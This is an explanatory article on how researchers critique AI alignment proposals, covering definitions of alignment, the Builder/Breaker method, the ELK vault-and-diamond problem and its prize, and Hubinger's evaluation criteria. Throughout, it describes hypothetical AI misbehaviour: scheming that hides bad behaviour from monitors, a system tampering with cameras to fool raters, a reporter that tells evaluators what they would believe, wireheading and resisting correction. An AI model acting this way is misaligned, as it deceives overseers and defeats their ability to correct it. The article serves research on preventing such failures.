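# How researchers critique proposals for aligning AI

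## What is an alignment proposal, and what does it mean to critique one?

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. An alignment proposal is a plan, method or argument for achieving this. A critique is a reasoned assessment of a proposal's strengths and weaknesses, addressed to its authors or to others who must judge it. Many proposals concern systems that nobody has built yet, so reviewers can't test these proposals directly. They rely largely on argument, with experiments on today's models as partial evidence.

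The word "alignment" has competing definitions. In a well-known one, from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned. Christiano admits that the definition is narrower than some others and "extremely imprecise", because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system, and "what H wants" is even harder to define. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave the same property the more specific name "intent alignment".

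Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, instead define a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) They count a model as acting knowingly even if training has taught it to sincerely believe that a harmful action is good. By Christiano's definition, such a model could still be aligned, since it might be trying to do what its operator wants. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every fact about a training method but disagree about whether it had produced an aligned system.

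### Methods, agendas and whole plans

Researchers use the word "proposal" for three rather different things.

A training method is a procedure for changing how a model behaves. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that such raters would prefer.

A research agenda is a line of work that might later lead to a method. Guaranteed-safe AI is an example. Its supporters want AI systems to produce outputs, such as computer code, with a quantitative guarantee that the outputs meet a formal safety specification, according to Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

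A developer's whole plan combines many methods and explains how they should work together. Shah and colleagues present Google DeepMind's plan. They want to train a model to pursue the intended goals but still treat it as an untrusted insider, using monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if the training has failed. Christiano defines alignment as avoiding a conflict of preferences between an AI system and its operator, which he separates from containing a system that already has different preferences. By his definition, only the training half of DeepMind's plan is alignment.

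What counts as a serious flaw depends on whether a reviewer is looking at a method, an agenda or a whole plan. A counterexample is a case that fits a proposal's assumptions and still ends in failure. It can refute a method whose authors claim that it works in general. It is much less damaging to an agenda, whose authors already concede that the problem is open. In a whole plan, a flaw in one layer may not matter if another layer covers it, so the reviewer has to ask whether a single fault would defeat both.

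In practice, one document can fit more than one of these labels. Shah and colleagues call theirs a research agenda, "a roadmap rather than a solution", but they also present it as their company's approach to severe risks. A reviewer who reads it as a finished plan will mostly find gaps that it already lists. But if reviewers read it only as an agenda, they may never ask what the company would do if powerful systems arrived before the research was done. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that such systems will arrive by 2030.

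### Why review is unusually hard

Shah and colleagues say that almost any alignment plan faces the same difficulty, which is that overseers struggle to tell whether a model's output is good or bad once the model is more capable than they are. Their example is a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Reviewing a proposal is harder still, because the reviewer has no output to examine.

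Scalable oversight is the general name for attempts to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot directly evaluate, usually with help from other AI systems. Google DeepMind's researchers prefer the name "amplified oversight". In one version, developers train two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. If one copy includes a subtle error that the judge would miss, the other should find and explain it.

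It is hard to justify waiting for better evidence when the possible harm is very large. Shah and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that developers must prepare safeguards before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities that make the safeguards necessary. They cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to rule out by theoretical analysis that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere. Reviewers of alignment plans are in a weaker position, though, because they have nothing comparable to the well-tested equations those physicists could reason from.

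The plan assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will not leap ahead when computing power and research effort grow gradually. If this holds, developers can keep testing the plan as systems improve, and can discover a false assumption before it becomes disastrous. A reviewer who expects sudden leaps has reason to doubt much of the plan, even if its parts work well today. This makes continuity a crux, meaning a disputed claim that would change someone's conclusion if it were settled.

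Tests may also miss the failure that matters. A model could behave well during training to avoid being corrected, then behave differently after release. Researchers call this deceptive alignment or scheming. Reviewers would struggle to detect it from test results, because a method that produced such a model would get the same results as a method that worked. Shah and colleagues warn that developers who use a monitor's reports as a training signal may also teach the system to hide its bad behaviour.

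Tests call for caution even when no deception is involved. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult for evaluators to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

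Researchers also disagree about what the problem is. The website for Arb Research's survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, matches research agendas to a list of core problems, which it presents as one view of the field. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 to corrigibility. A corrigible AI system accepts being shut down or modified, which a system pursuing a goal has reasons to resist. These counts are rough. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, and one researcher reported that the entry for their group contained invented titles and a critique that did not seem to exist. Still, someone who thinks corrigibility is the central problem would conclude that much of the field's work doesn't address it, however good that work is.

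### The importance question and the detail question

A discussion on LessWrong, a website that hosts much of the field's informal writing, produced a useful way to separate these disagreements from ordinary fault-finding. The opening post, *Review AI Alignment posts*, invited readers to review alignment posts from 2021. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind plan, was doubtful. He expected reviewers to repeat old arguments about whether the work was worth doing at all, but he would usually get more from a discussion of the details.

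Another participant suggested a review in two sections. One would cover how important the work is, for instance whether it addresses what the reviewer sees as a core alignment problem. The other would cover the research itself, including methodological flaws and ideas for further work. This gives two questions to ask of any proposal:

- **The importance question:** if the work succeeded, would it help with a problem that matters?
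- **The detail question:** do the work's own claims, methods and reasoning hold up?

For the scheme with two copies of a model and a human judge, the detail question is whether the second copy really finds the errors that the first one hides, and whether the judge can follow the explanation. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they only hypothesise that hard questions reduce to ones people can supervise, and that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple ones. Even if all of this works and the judge's verdicts are excellent, the model may still behave badly in situations unlike any in its training. The importance question is therefore how much of the danger good verdicts remove.

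Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, raise a stronger objection about importance. They accept that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but argue that aligned AGI also creates a substantial risk, because people could misuse it catastrophically. Many current alignment techniques, and their foreseeable improvements, plausibly increase that risk. Refining the details of these techniques would not answer the objection, because the risk comes from their success. The objection doesn't rule out alignment research in general, since they also hold that some approaches could, in principle, reduce the risk of misalignment without increasing the risk of misuse.

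The participant who suggested the two sections thought that academic reviewers generally assess both importance and detail, while forum commenters discuss importance a lot and detail little. Shah replied that academic reviewers put most of their effort into the details. On importance, they typically check only that a paper addresses a problem their discipline already recognises and does not repeat earlier work. This check works only in a discipline with a settled list of problems, which alignment lacks. Nobody in *Review AI Alignment posts* counted comments or reviews, so the contrast between reviewers and forums is based on the impressions of a few experienced people.

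Shah wanted more detail because he can work out how much to change his mind far more easily when somebody else has examined the evidence and marked where it is stronger or weaker than it looks. Reviews about the big picture usually told him things he had heard before. This preference is sensible for an expert who knows the existing arguments, but a newcomer or a funder may not have heard them. Another participant thought reviews of detail may be most useful soon after publication, and judgements of importance a couple of years later.

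### Schools of thought

A reviewer's answer to the importance question depends heavily on their school of thought, meaning a group of researchers who share assumptions about what makes alignment hard and what counts as progress.

Researchers who put theory first think the field does not yet understand its own basic concepts. The best-known work of this kind is agent foundations, which is most closely associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The *Shallow review* describes it as an attempt to clarify and formalise notions such as agency, optimisation and abstraction, which might then help in planning how to align a system far more capable than people. These researchers consider good results on current models weak evidence about the systems they worry about.

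A much larger group runs experiments on current models, improves what works, and expects to handle new problems as they appear. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, describes the AI companies' version as taking RLHF as far as it will go, using smarter AI systems to strengthen human supervision, and eventually having AI systems help with alignment research. This work also rests on assumptions. The *Shallow review* lists about a dozen for steering, a technique in which researchers adjust a model's internal representations while it runs. Two of these are that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that tuning a model towards wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour.

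Worst-case algorithm design falls somewhere between the two. Its practitioners, chiefly at the Alignment Research Center, look for training procedures that would work on modern machine learning systems. But they reject a procedure as soon as someone describes a plausible case in which it fails, even if that case seems unlikely. They often use a method called Builder/Breaker, in which the builder proposes a plan and the breaker looks for such cases.

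Part of the disagreement is about time. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some approaches could offer more robust and general theoretical guarantees, but doubt that those approaches will be ready soon enough. They favour measures that developers can apply to current systems at short notice, and accept some flaws. Someone who expects powerful AI to take decades, or who thinks the flaws will be fatal, would weigh the same facts differently.

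### Where critique has taken place

For most of the field's history, researchers have published their critiques as comments on websites. According to the EA Forum's page on the subject, the AI Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018 and replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which was set up around 2015. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) described the site as a hub for technical research and discussion, with an emphasis on making it easier for newcomers to start. Prizes appeared at about the same time, with the AI Alignment Prize starting towards the end of 2017 (*Timeline of AI safety*).

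Much critique never became public. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, Shah said that he gave feedback on papers directly to their authors, and guessed that publishing it would take perhaps ten times the work, since he would have to write for strangers and meet a higher standard. Another participant mentioned detailed reviews of a post in private documents before it appeared. Outsiders who see few comments therefore cannot tell whether anyone has checked the work. The invitation to review the posts of 2021, for which readers had nominated 88 alignment posts, was one attempt to make more critique public. The planned journal *Alignment*, whose reviewers are to be paid, is a more formal attempt.

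The newest setting for these critiques is the AI companies themselves. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), although any of them could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. OpenAI has since signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has promised these evaluators access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models when an assessment needs it.

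## How do reviewers look for the flaw in a proposal?

Reviewers who can't test a proposal can still try to describe a situation in which it would fail. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano explains the research method he has built around this idea. He alternates between thinking of an algorithm that might produce an aligned AI system and thinking of a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong.

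He uses "badly wrong" mainly to mean egregious misalignment, his term for an AI system strategically deceiving people and resisting their attempts to correct it. He also rejects an algorithm if it is uncompetitive, meaning that developers who used it would fall behind those who didn't. The task would be much easier without this requirement, because developers could avoid many dangers by giving up the most powerful methods.

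### Propose, break, revise

In outline, the method works like this:

1. Propose an algorithm, which can be vague at first.
2. Look for a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or is uncompetitive. Ideally, the story defeats a whole class of similar algorithms.
3. If no story comes to mind, fill in more details of the algorithm, since a concrete algorithm is easier to break. If a precise version still survives, build it and see how it works in practice.
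4. If a story holds up, use it as a guide to designing a new algorithm, and start again.
5. If every algorithm looks doomed and no new one comes to mind, examine the stories more closely. Some may contradict themselves or known facts about the world.

Sometimes the stories survive this examination too. Christiano then tries to combine them into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he would count as a second kind of success.

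One of Christiano's examples is a simple algorithm. An AI system predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan that leads to a highly rated video. In Christiano's story of how this fails, the system understands the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan that acquires influence in ways they can't see, then uses that influence to hack the cameras and show the raters fake footage they would like. He thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. He rejects the algorithm anyway, because nothing in the story contradicts what he knows about the real world.

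A story about how a proposal would fail can also be wrong. Christiano tried to break a proposal called imitative generalisation, in which developers search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to make good predictions. In his story, the AI system simulated the world atom by atom, and people couldn't find familiar objects in it. He then noticed that this was impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. But a more realistic version, in which the system merely used concepts alien to people, caused the same difficulty, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

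In the comments on Paul Christiano's *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked how compelling a story about an algorithm failing must be before the researcher looks for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. This puts most of the burden of proof on the person defending the algorithm.

### Why work in the worst case?

Whether most machine learning techniques for avoiding misalignment work depends on facts that nobody yet knows, such as what large neural networks learn and how their behaviour changes with scale. Christiano wants an algorithm that would work however those facts turn out, which he calls working in the worst case.

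*My research methodology* argues that this higher standard could make research easier. Thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is often quicker than working out how it would usually behave. Researchers can also study very simple imaginary cases, since the algorithm has to work in those too, and they don't need to forecast what future AI will look like.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, add a reason more related to safety. They fear that a strategy that works for human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to develop another. Any method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people has this weakness, and it may fail with little warning.

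Christiano guesses that there is a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He bases this estimate largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One is that researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or clearly understand why it has no solution. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because "plausible story" has no precise definition. A computer scientist can write down exactly the case that defeats an algorithm, but a story about the world always leaves out some details.

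Even if Christiano's guess is right, a strategy that meets this standard might not be safe. People could fail to find a story because the strategy works, or because they can't imagine how it fails. At best, he expects convincing arguments rather than a proof of safety, along with some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, followed by much more practical work. He also thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work will matter, so he wants theoretical and empirical research to proceed in parallel.

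### The vault and the diamond

The best-known worked example of the method is in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano and his co-authors wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They present it as a game of Builder/Breaker, in which the builder proposes training strategies.

Their problem, usually called ELK, is how to train an AI model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many mechanical devices. An AI system operates the devices because the owner doesn't know how. Part of the system, called the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

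The danger is that some actions make the footage look good even though the diamond has been stolen. The system might replace the diamond with a fake, for instance, or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must represent in some form that the camera has stopped showing the real room. So the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

The builder first proposes giving the predictor a second output, the reporter, which answers questions in ordinary language and can use all of the predictor's internal calculations. Developers train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI system operates the vault and people can tell exactly what happened. They hope it will still answer honestly in hard cases.

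The breaker has to specify how the predictor works, and chooses a Bayes net, which is a network of variables such as "the diamond is in the room". Arrows show which variables depend on which, so evidence about some changes the probabilities of the rest. People reason with a Bayes net too, but with different variables. The predictor might have one for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is.

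The builder hopes training will produce what Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, a reporter that infers the human variables from the predictor's variables and answers accordingly. If the predictor's variables show the diamond in the robber's bag, this reporter answers that the diamond is gone.

But training could instead produce the human simulator. This reporter takes only the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" as follows:

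| Situation | Used in training? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak AI system protects the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weak AI system tampers with the camera clumsily and the diamond is gone | Yes | No | No | No |
| A strong AI system swaps the diamond without leaving any visible sign | No | No | No | **Yes** |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels that people supply. In the easy cases, people's beliefs are true, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, and the data does not favour the honest one. If people make mistakes when labelling, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes while the direct translator has a higher loss for answering correctly.

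The builder may object that the breaker's case is implausible, but pointing out that real neural networks are messier than Bayes nets isn't enough. Christiano and colleagues agree that they are messier, but think that a network could plausibly reason like a Bayes net about some things, and a worst-case strategy must work in those cases too. They also see no reason why messiness would make a reporter more honest.

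To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it has the information to answer correctly. The swapped diamond meets all three conditions, but a dispute over whether a badly chipped diamond still counts as "the diamond" would not.

### A fix, and how it fails

One natural fix is to collect better data by having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator then labels the footage, since they know what they did.

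Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9 to tamper with the camera. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that the footage is real. A reporter that imitates this observer will get the answer wrong during training, while the direct translator will usually get it right. The fix therefore works against the original human simulator.

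The breaker responds with a better simulator. It still uses only human concepts, but it reasons more thoroughly than any one observer would, checking for signs of all 100 weaknesses, so it catches the operator's trick. It makes a mistake only when the operator has fooled the predictor too, and then the direct translator makes the same mistake, so the training data again can't distinguish the two reporters.

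The direct translator and the improved simulator give different answers when the strong AI system takes over. The system might exploit transistor physics that people don't understand to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to them. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the improved simulator would miss it because the human concepts it works with don't include the relevant physics.

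After further attempts to improve the data, Christiano and colleagues turn to regularisers. A regulariser is an extra penalty during training that favours some solutions over others, even when they give identical answers. For example, developers could penalise a reporter for being complicated or for using a lot of computation. The researchers find counterexamples to these penalties too, but they think penalising computation is more promising and leave it open for further research.

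### The ELK prize

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to submit proposals. An entry had to survive all the counterexamples that ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need to find a new one, but it didn't have to solve ELK. ARC listed nine features of a hard case, such as a predictor that is far larger than the human Bayes net, and tampering that no later action could reveal. It offered $5,000 for an entry that met this standard, and up to $50,000 for a promising idea that ARC had not considered or that took a new idea to break.

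The Alignment Research Center ran its ELK contest in early 2022. The first round covered 30 proposals from 25 people and led to $70,000 in awards, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. *ELK prize results* reports that the contest received 197 proposals in all and awarded $274,000, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. No entry received the $50,000 prize.

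ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families and gave the counterexamples that defeat each family, rather than publishing a separate verdict on each entry. It could do this because proposals that differ in detail often fail for the same reason. For instance, several people suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers vary with what is really happening in the vault, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. They proposed different ways to measure this variation, but a bad reporter can defeat all of them without being honest. It can make its answers vary by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the events that would fit the footage.

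Some entries got much further, including a proposal credited to Sam Marks that developers might penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the world has changed only a little. For example, a thief might commit a series of robberies, each time putting up a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it is too fast for the camera to catch. The direct translator would describe the last two robberies in nearly the same way, but the human simulator would suddenly switch from reporting that the diamond was gone to reporting that it was safe.

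It is hard to measure "a little". The obvious way is to check how much the predictor's internal state has changed. But the predictor might store its picture of the world as something like a list of sentences, in which case adding the word "not" would barely change its state but completely change the facts it describes. An honest reporter's answers would then jump as well. Alignment Research Center staff looked for a definition of continuity that avoids this problem but had not yet found one.

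The organisers were pleased by the number and quality of the entries, but they had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. Most explored approaches that ARC had already considered. One explanation is that there are only so many natural ideas about ELK, and ARC had found most of them. But the entrants had also all read the same report, with the same examples and list of counterexamples. ARC had told them that better data probably wouldn't be enough, and that they should look for penalties based on the model's internal structure. Shared guidance like this tends to produce similar proposals even if there are other good ideas to find.

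The contest is good evidence that strangers can learn the game quickly and play it well enough to produce ideas and counterexamples new to its inventors. It is weaker evidence that the game picks out the right proposals, because ARC wrote the counterexamples, judged the entries and had no outside standard to check its judgements against. The organisers acknowledged that they made many "fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and probably made plenty of mistakes. They also warned that failing to win a prize did not consistently mean an idea had little value.

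### ELK in 2026

Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be well on the way to solving ELK or understand much better why it is hard. As of 2026, ELK remains unsolved, but other researchers have made part of the difficulty precise.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem in mathematical terms. Suppose someone asks an AI system about a fact Y that people can't observe, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They call the answer y honest if it is the most probable value of Y given the system's own beliefs and what it observes:

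P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the system observes), for every other value y′.

The human simulator, also called the evaluation simulator, reports the most probable value given what the evaluator observes. Its answer can differ from one based on what the system knows whenever the system has information that the evaluator lacks.

During training, the system receives a reward of 1 if it gives the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator is always right during training, both the simulator and a sufficiently capable and well-informed honest system receive full reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside the training data, a training strategy that does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training may produce the simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes errors during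 training, and the errors follow a pattern the system can learn, every system that performs as well as possible is a simulator.

This supports the original counterexample. Christiano and colleagues had said that a breaker may leave a case vague only if it could be made more precise, and the central step in the vault story has now been made precise as a theorem. But the result about a perfect evaluator shows only that the simulator is possible, not how likely training is to produce one. Real training methods may favour some solutions over others, and a theorem about behaviour doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. This sets aside the mismatch of concepts that ARC's report focused on, and they offer no solution of their own.

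The vault example still shapes new proposals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator to motivate a training method. The method exposes a model to evaluators of varying quality and is meant to make it behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking its work. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats ELK as a challenge to any safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) based on an AI system's honesty. The paper proposes a predictor that people can question directly about hidden facts, but concedes that the predictor could in principle hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

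### A game with two players on the same side

The alignment researcher Abram Demski, who won one of the ELK prizes, thinks Builder/Breaker works best as a cooperative game. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he argues that both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe and divide the work of finding it. The breaker is mainly responsible for making sure they don't accept a plan that would fail, and the builder for making sure they don't throw away one that would work.

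Alignment researchers often discuss wireheading, in which an AI system seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task that the reward was meant to encourage. Demski says that the breaker claims only that reward signals can't rule out wireheading, not that it will happen, because a system that cares about the task and a system that cares about the signal can receive exactly the same rewards. If a builder's plan relied on wireheading, the breaker should ask what would happen if the system didn't wirehead.

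Demski gives the breaker two jobs. One is to show that an assumption is less likely than the builder thinks, by describing a plausible case in which it is false. The other is to find a gap in the reasoning, a case in which all the assumptions are true and the outcome is still bad. The builder can respond by arguing in more detail or by openly stating another assumption. This exchange gradually moves the plan towards the kind of explicit argument that Demski thinks AI safety needs.

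Demski's version also allows for probabilities. In ARC's version, a builder can't dismiss a counterexample merely because it is unlikely. Demski lets the builder claim that a plan will probably work, without claiming certainty, as long as the assumptions behind that claim are explicit. In the comments, he gives the example of a builder who assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads. The breaker points out that they could all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be far too high if failure would be catastrophic. With billions of coins, the chance is small enough to ignore.

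Demski notes, however, that one unlikely counterexample may suggest many others of the same kind, which together are too probable to ignore. A builder who dismisses each one as unlikely could end up with a plan that will probably fail.

### Does the game narrow the search too early?

A commenter who posts as TurnTrout objected to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, arguing that the game leads researchers to treat one speculative danger after another as settled and to give up the plans each one would defeat. According to TurnTrout, researchers end up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space", working on complicated schemes that may have little to do with how AI systems really behave.

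In TurnTrout's example, which also involves a diamond, developers first train a network to predict data and imitate people, then reward it for approaching diamonds. The breaker says that the network might learn to care about the reward process itself. TurnTrout conjectures that at this stage the network wouldn't have a detailed model of its own training. If the early rewards strengthened its concept of a diamond, that concept would guide its later behaviour, and it might never come to care about the reward process. Researchers could investigate whether this is right by identifying the concepts that influence the network's decisions, rewarding it, and seeing which ones grow stronger. But in TurnTrout's experience, people playing the game tend to conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, and move on without asking when it might.

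TurnTrout also distinguishes choosing a plan from choosing what to study. If developers had to commit to a plan tomorrow, they would have to count every unresolved doubt against it, but when there is time to learn more, a large doubt may be a reason to run an experiment.

Demski replied that the game already allows for this. The builder can answer the breaker with the same argument TurnTrout had made, or test the disputed assumption. Demski compared the process to searching a tree, in which researchers set aside an unpromising branch but return to it if they get stuck elsewhere. He suggested that if people treat every counterexample as decisive, the problem may be how they play rather than the game itself.

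TurnTrout largely accepted this and agreed that the criticism should target the game as people usually play it. The evidence for that narrower claim was TurnTrout's own, admittedly imperfect, memory of playing. Nobody in the discussion offered records of real games showing how often players drop a good plan too soon.

Demski's reply works better for his own version of the game than for Christiano's. If players can weigh probabilities, a builder can defend a simple plan by showing that the danger is unlikely. In the worst-case version, TurnTrout's plan would fail as soon as the breaker described a plausible network that does model its own training, and experiments on other networks wouldn't change that. Christiano accepts this because he is looking for an algorithm that doesn't depend on facts like whether a network models its own training. He can therefore reject a plan without predicting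 that it will fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues say that some of the simplest approaches to ELK remain largely unexplored and would probably play a role in a practical attempt at alignment.

Demski and TurnTrout also had a disagreement that no change to the rules would resolve. Demski admitted to a bias against the kind of experiments TurnTrout wanted, because he doesn't see how to generalise confidently from today's networks to much more capable ones. He suspects that a large enough network already contains, by chance, parts that model the training process, so training would have to actively select against them. TurnTrout expects early training to favour simpler concepts. Demski called this a crux. If someone had a measure of simplicity and good reason to believe that it filtered out networks that model their own training, he would consider the problem of hidden, deceptive goals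 basically solved. He knew of several attempts to make that argument, but none had succeeded.

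## By what standards is a proposal judged?

How much a flaw matters depends on what the proposal ought to achieve, and several researchers have written down criteria for that.

### Hubinger's four tests

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared eleven plans for building advanced AI with machine learning. Hubinger, then at MIRI, thought that earlier writers had mostly examined one plan at a time. They had also concentrated on whether the training objective was a good one, and neglected whether the trained model would actually pursue it. He put four questions to every plan:

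- Outer alignment: if a model really tried to achieve the objective used in training, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: why would training produce a model that tries to achieve this objective and not some other one?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford the training without losing that lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the work that people want advanced AI to do?

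The questions about competitiveness rule out plans that are safe only because they achieve nothing. Hubinger's extreme example is to "do nothing", which can't directly cause a catastrophe but won't prevent one either. He separates the cost of training from the usefulness of the resulting system because a plan can fail on either. For example, training a system by trial and error in a realistic environment may be too expensive, while a plan that produces only specialised systems may be affordable but fail to meet demand for general ones.

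One of the eleven plans is recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, people give feedback on what an AI system does, developers train a second model to predict that feedback, and the system learns to do whatever the second model scores highly. This fails when people can't judge what the system does. In the recursive version, people get help from systems already trained. A person assisted by model M₀ gives the feedback that trains M₁, a person assisted by M₁ gives the feedback that trains M₂, and so on. In the version that Hubinger assesses, the assisted person also looks for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, and developers train the model to make such behaviour less likely.

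Hubinger tests the outer alignment of recursive reward modelling by imagining perfect training at every step, continued without end. The result is an enormous tree in which people consult models that learned from people consulting other models. He calls it a very open question whether this tree would be aligned. Besides people, the tree contains models that maximise learned rewards, and some of these might have harmful goals. A rival plan, imitative amplification, trains each model to imitate a person assisted by models, so its ideal tree contains only people and is easier to reason about.

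Inner alignment depends largely on whether a person assisted by AI can keep deception from developing. Deceptive reasoning may be hard to spot directly, so Hubinger suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule it out. One candidate is myopia, which means the model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the assisted person would say, and ignores the consequences. But if the reward model looks ahead, it could be impossible to check that each step is myopic. Overseers might still be able to check that the system doesn't plan beyond one training episode, though that could be considerably harder.

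The plan looks better on training competitiveness, because people only have to judge behaviour, not demonstrate it. Its performance could also be strong, since the system could consider ideas that no person would have and learn long-term strategies. Hubinger warns that both strengths are potential dangers. If the models in the tree work toward different final answers, they might compete for control of it, making the system less safe and less useful.

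Hubinger doesn't reject recursive reward modelling on any of the four tests. He uses them to identify open questions and a conflict between safety and usefulness, which a reviewer who considered only one of the two would miss. He also cautions that he chose the versions of the plans himself, and that their creators might not endorse them.

### Training stories

Hubinger later proposed a different format, the training story, in the post *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) summarises its two main parts as the model that developers want (the training goal) and how they would get it (the training rationale). An author who writes only "We will reward helpful answers" has described a procedure, but still has to say what kind of model should come out of training and why training would produce it.

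The training goal for ELK is fairly clear, since developers want the direct translator. But they lack a training rationale that rules out the human simulator.

A training story can also describe a model that isn't supposed to pursue any objective. *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* includes an example from Hubinger's post in which developers hope that a nudge during training will be enough to prevent agentic optimisation, where the model starts acting to bring about goals. They use transparency tools, which show what is happening inside a model, mainly to check that the nudge has worked and to halt training if it hasn't. The question about outer alignment doesn't fit this plan well, because it is about what would happen if the model tried to achieve its training objective.

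Both the training process and the model it is meant to produce have to be competitive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* counts a proposal as a failure if the training is much harder to carry out than the alternatives, or if other AI systems would easily outcompete the intended model.

Reviewers can write a training story for somebody else's plan, but they may get it wrong. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories for SERI*, written for a research training programme in 2022, applies the format to several proposals without their authors' endorsement, and its writer admits to a relatively shallow understanding of them. If a reviewer can't complete the training rationale, the plan may have a gap, or the reviewer may have missed something the plan's author could explain.

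### Demski's robust argument

Abram Demski asks for more than a story about training. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he calls a plan robust if it comes with an argument for safety that has at least these properties:

- It states its assumptions clearly.
- Each assumption is as plausible as possible.
- There are as few assumptions as possible.
- Each step of the reasoning is sound.
- The conclusion is a meaningful guarantee of safety.

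A reviewer can use the last property to reject an argument that is valid but proves too little. For example, someone might prove that a model will behave well on its training examples when the danger lies in situations outside them.

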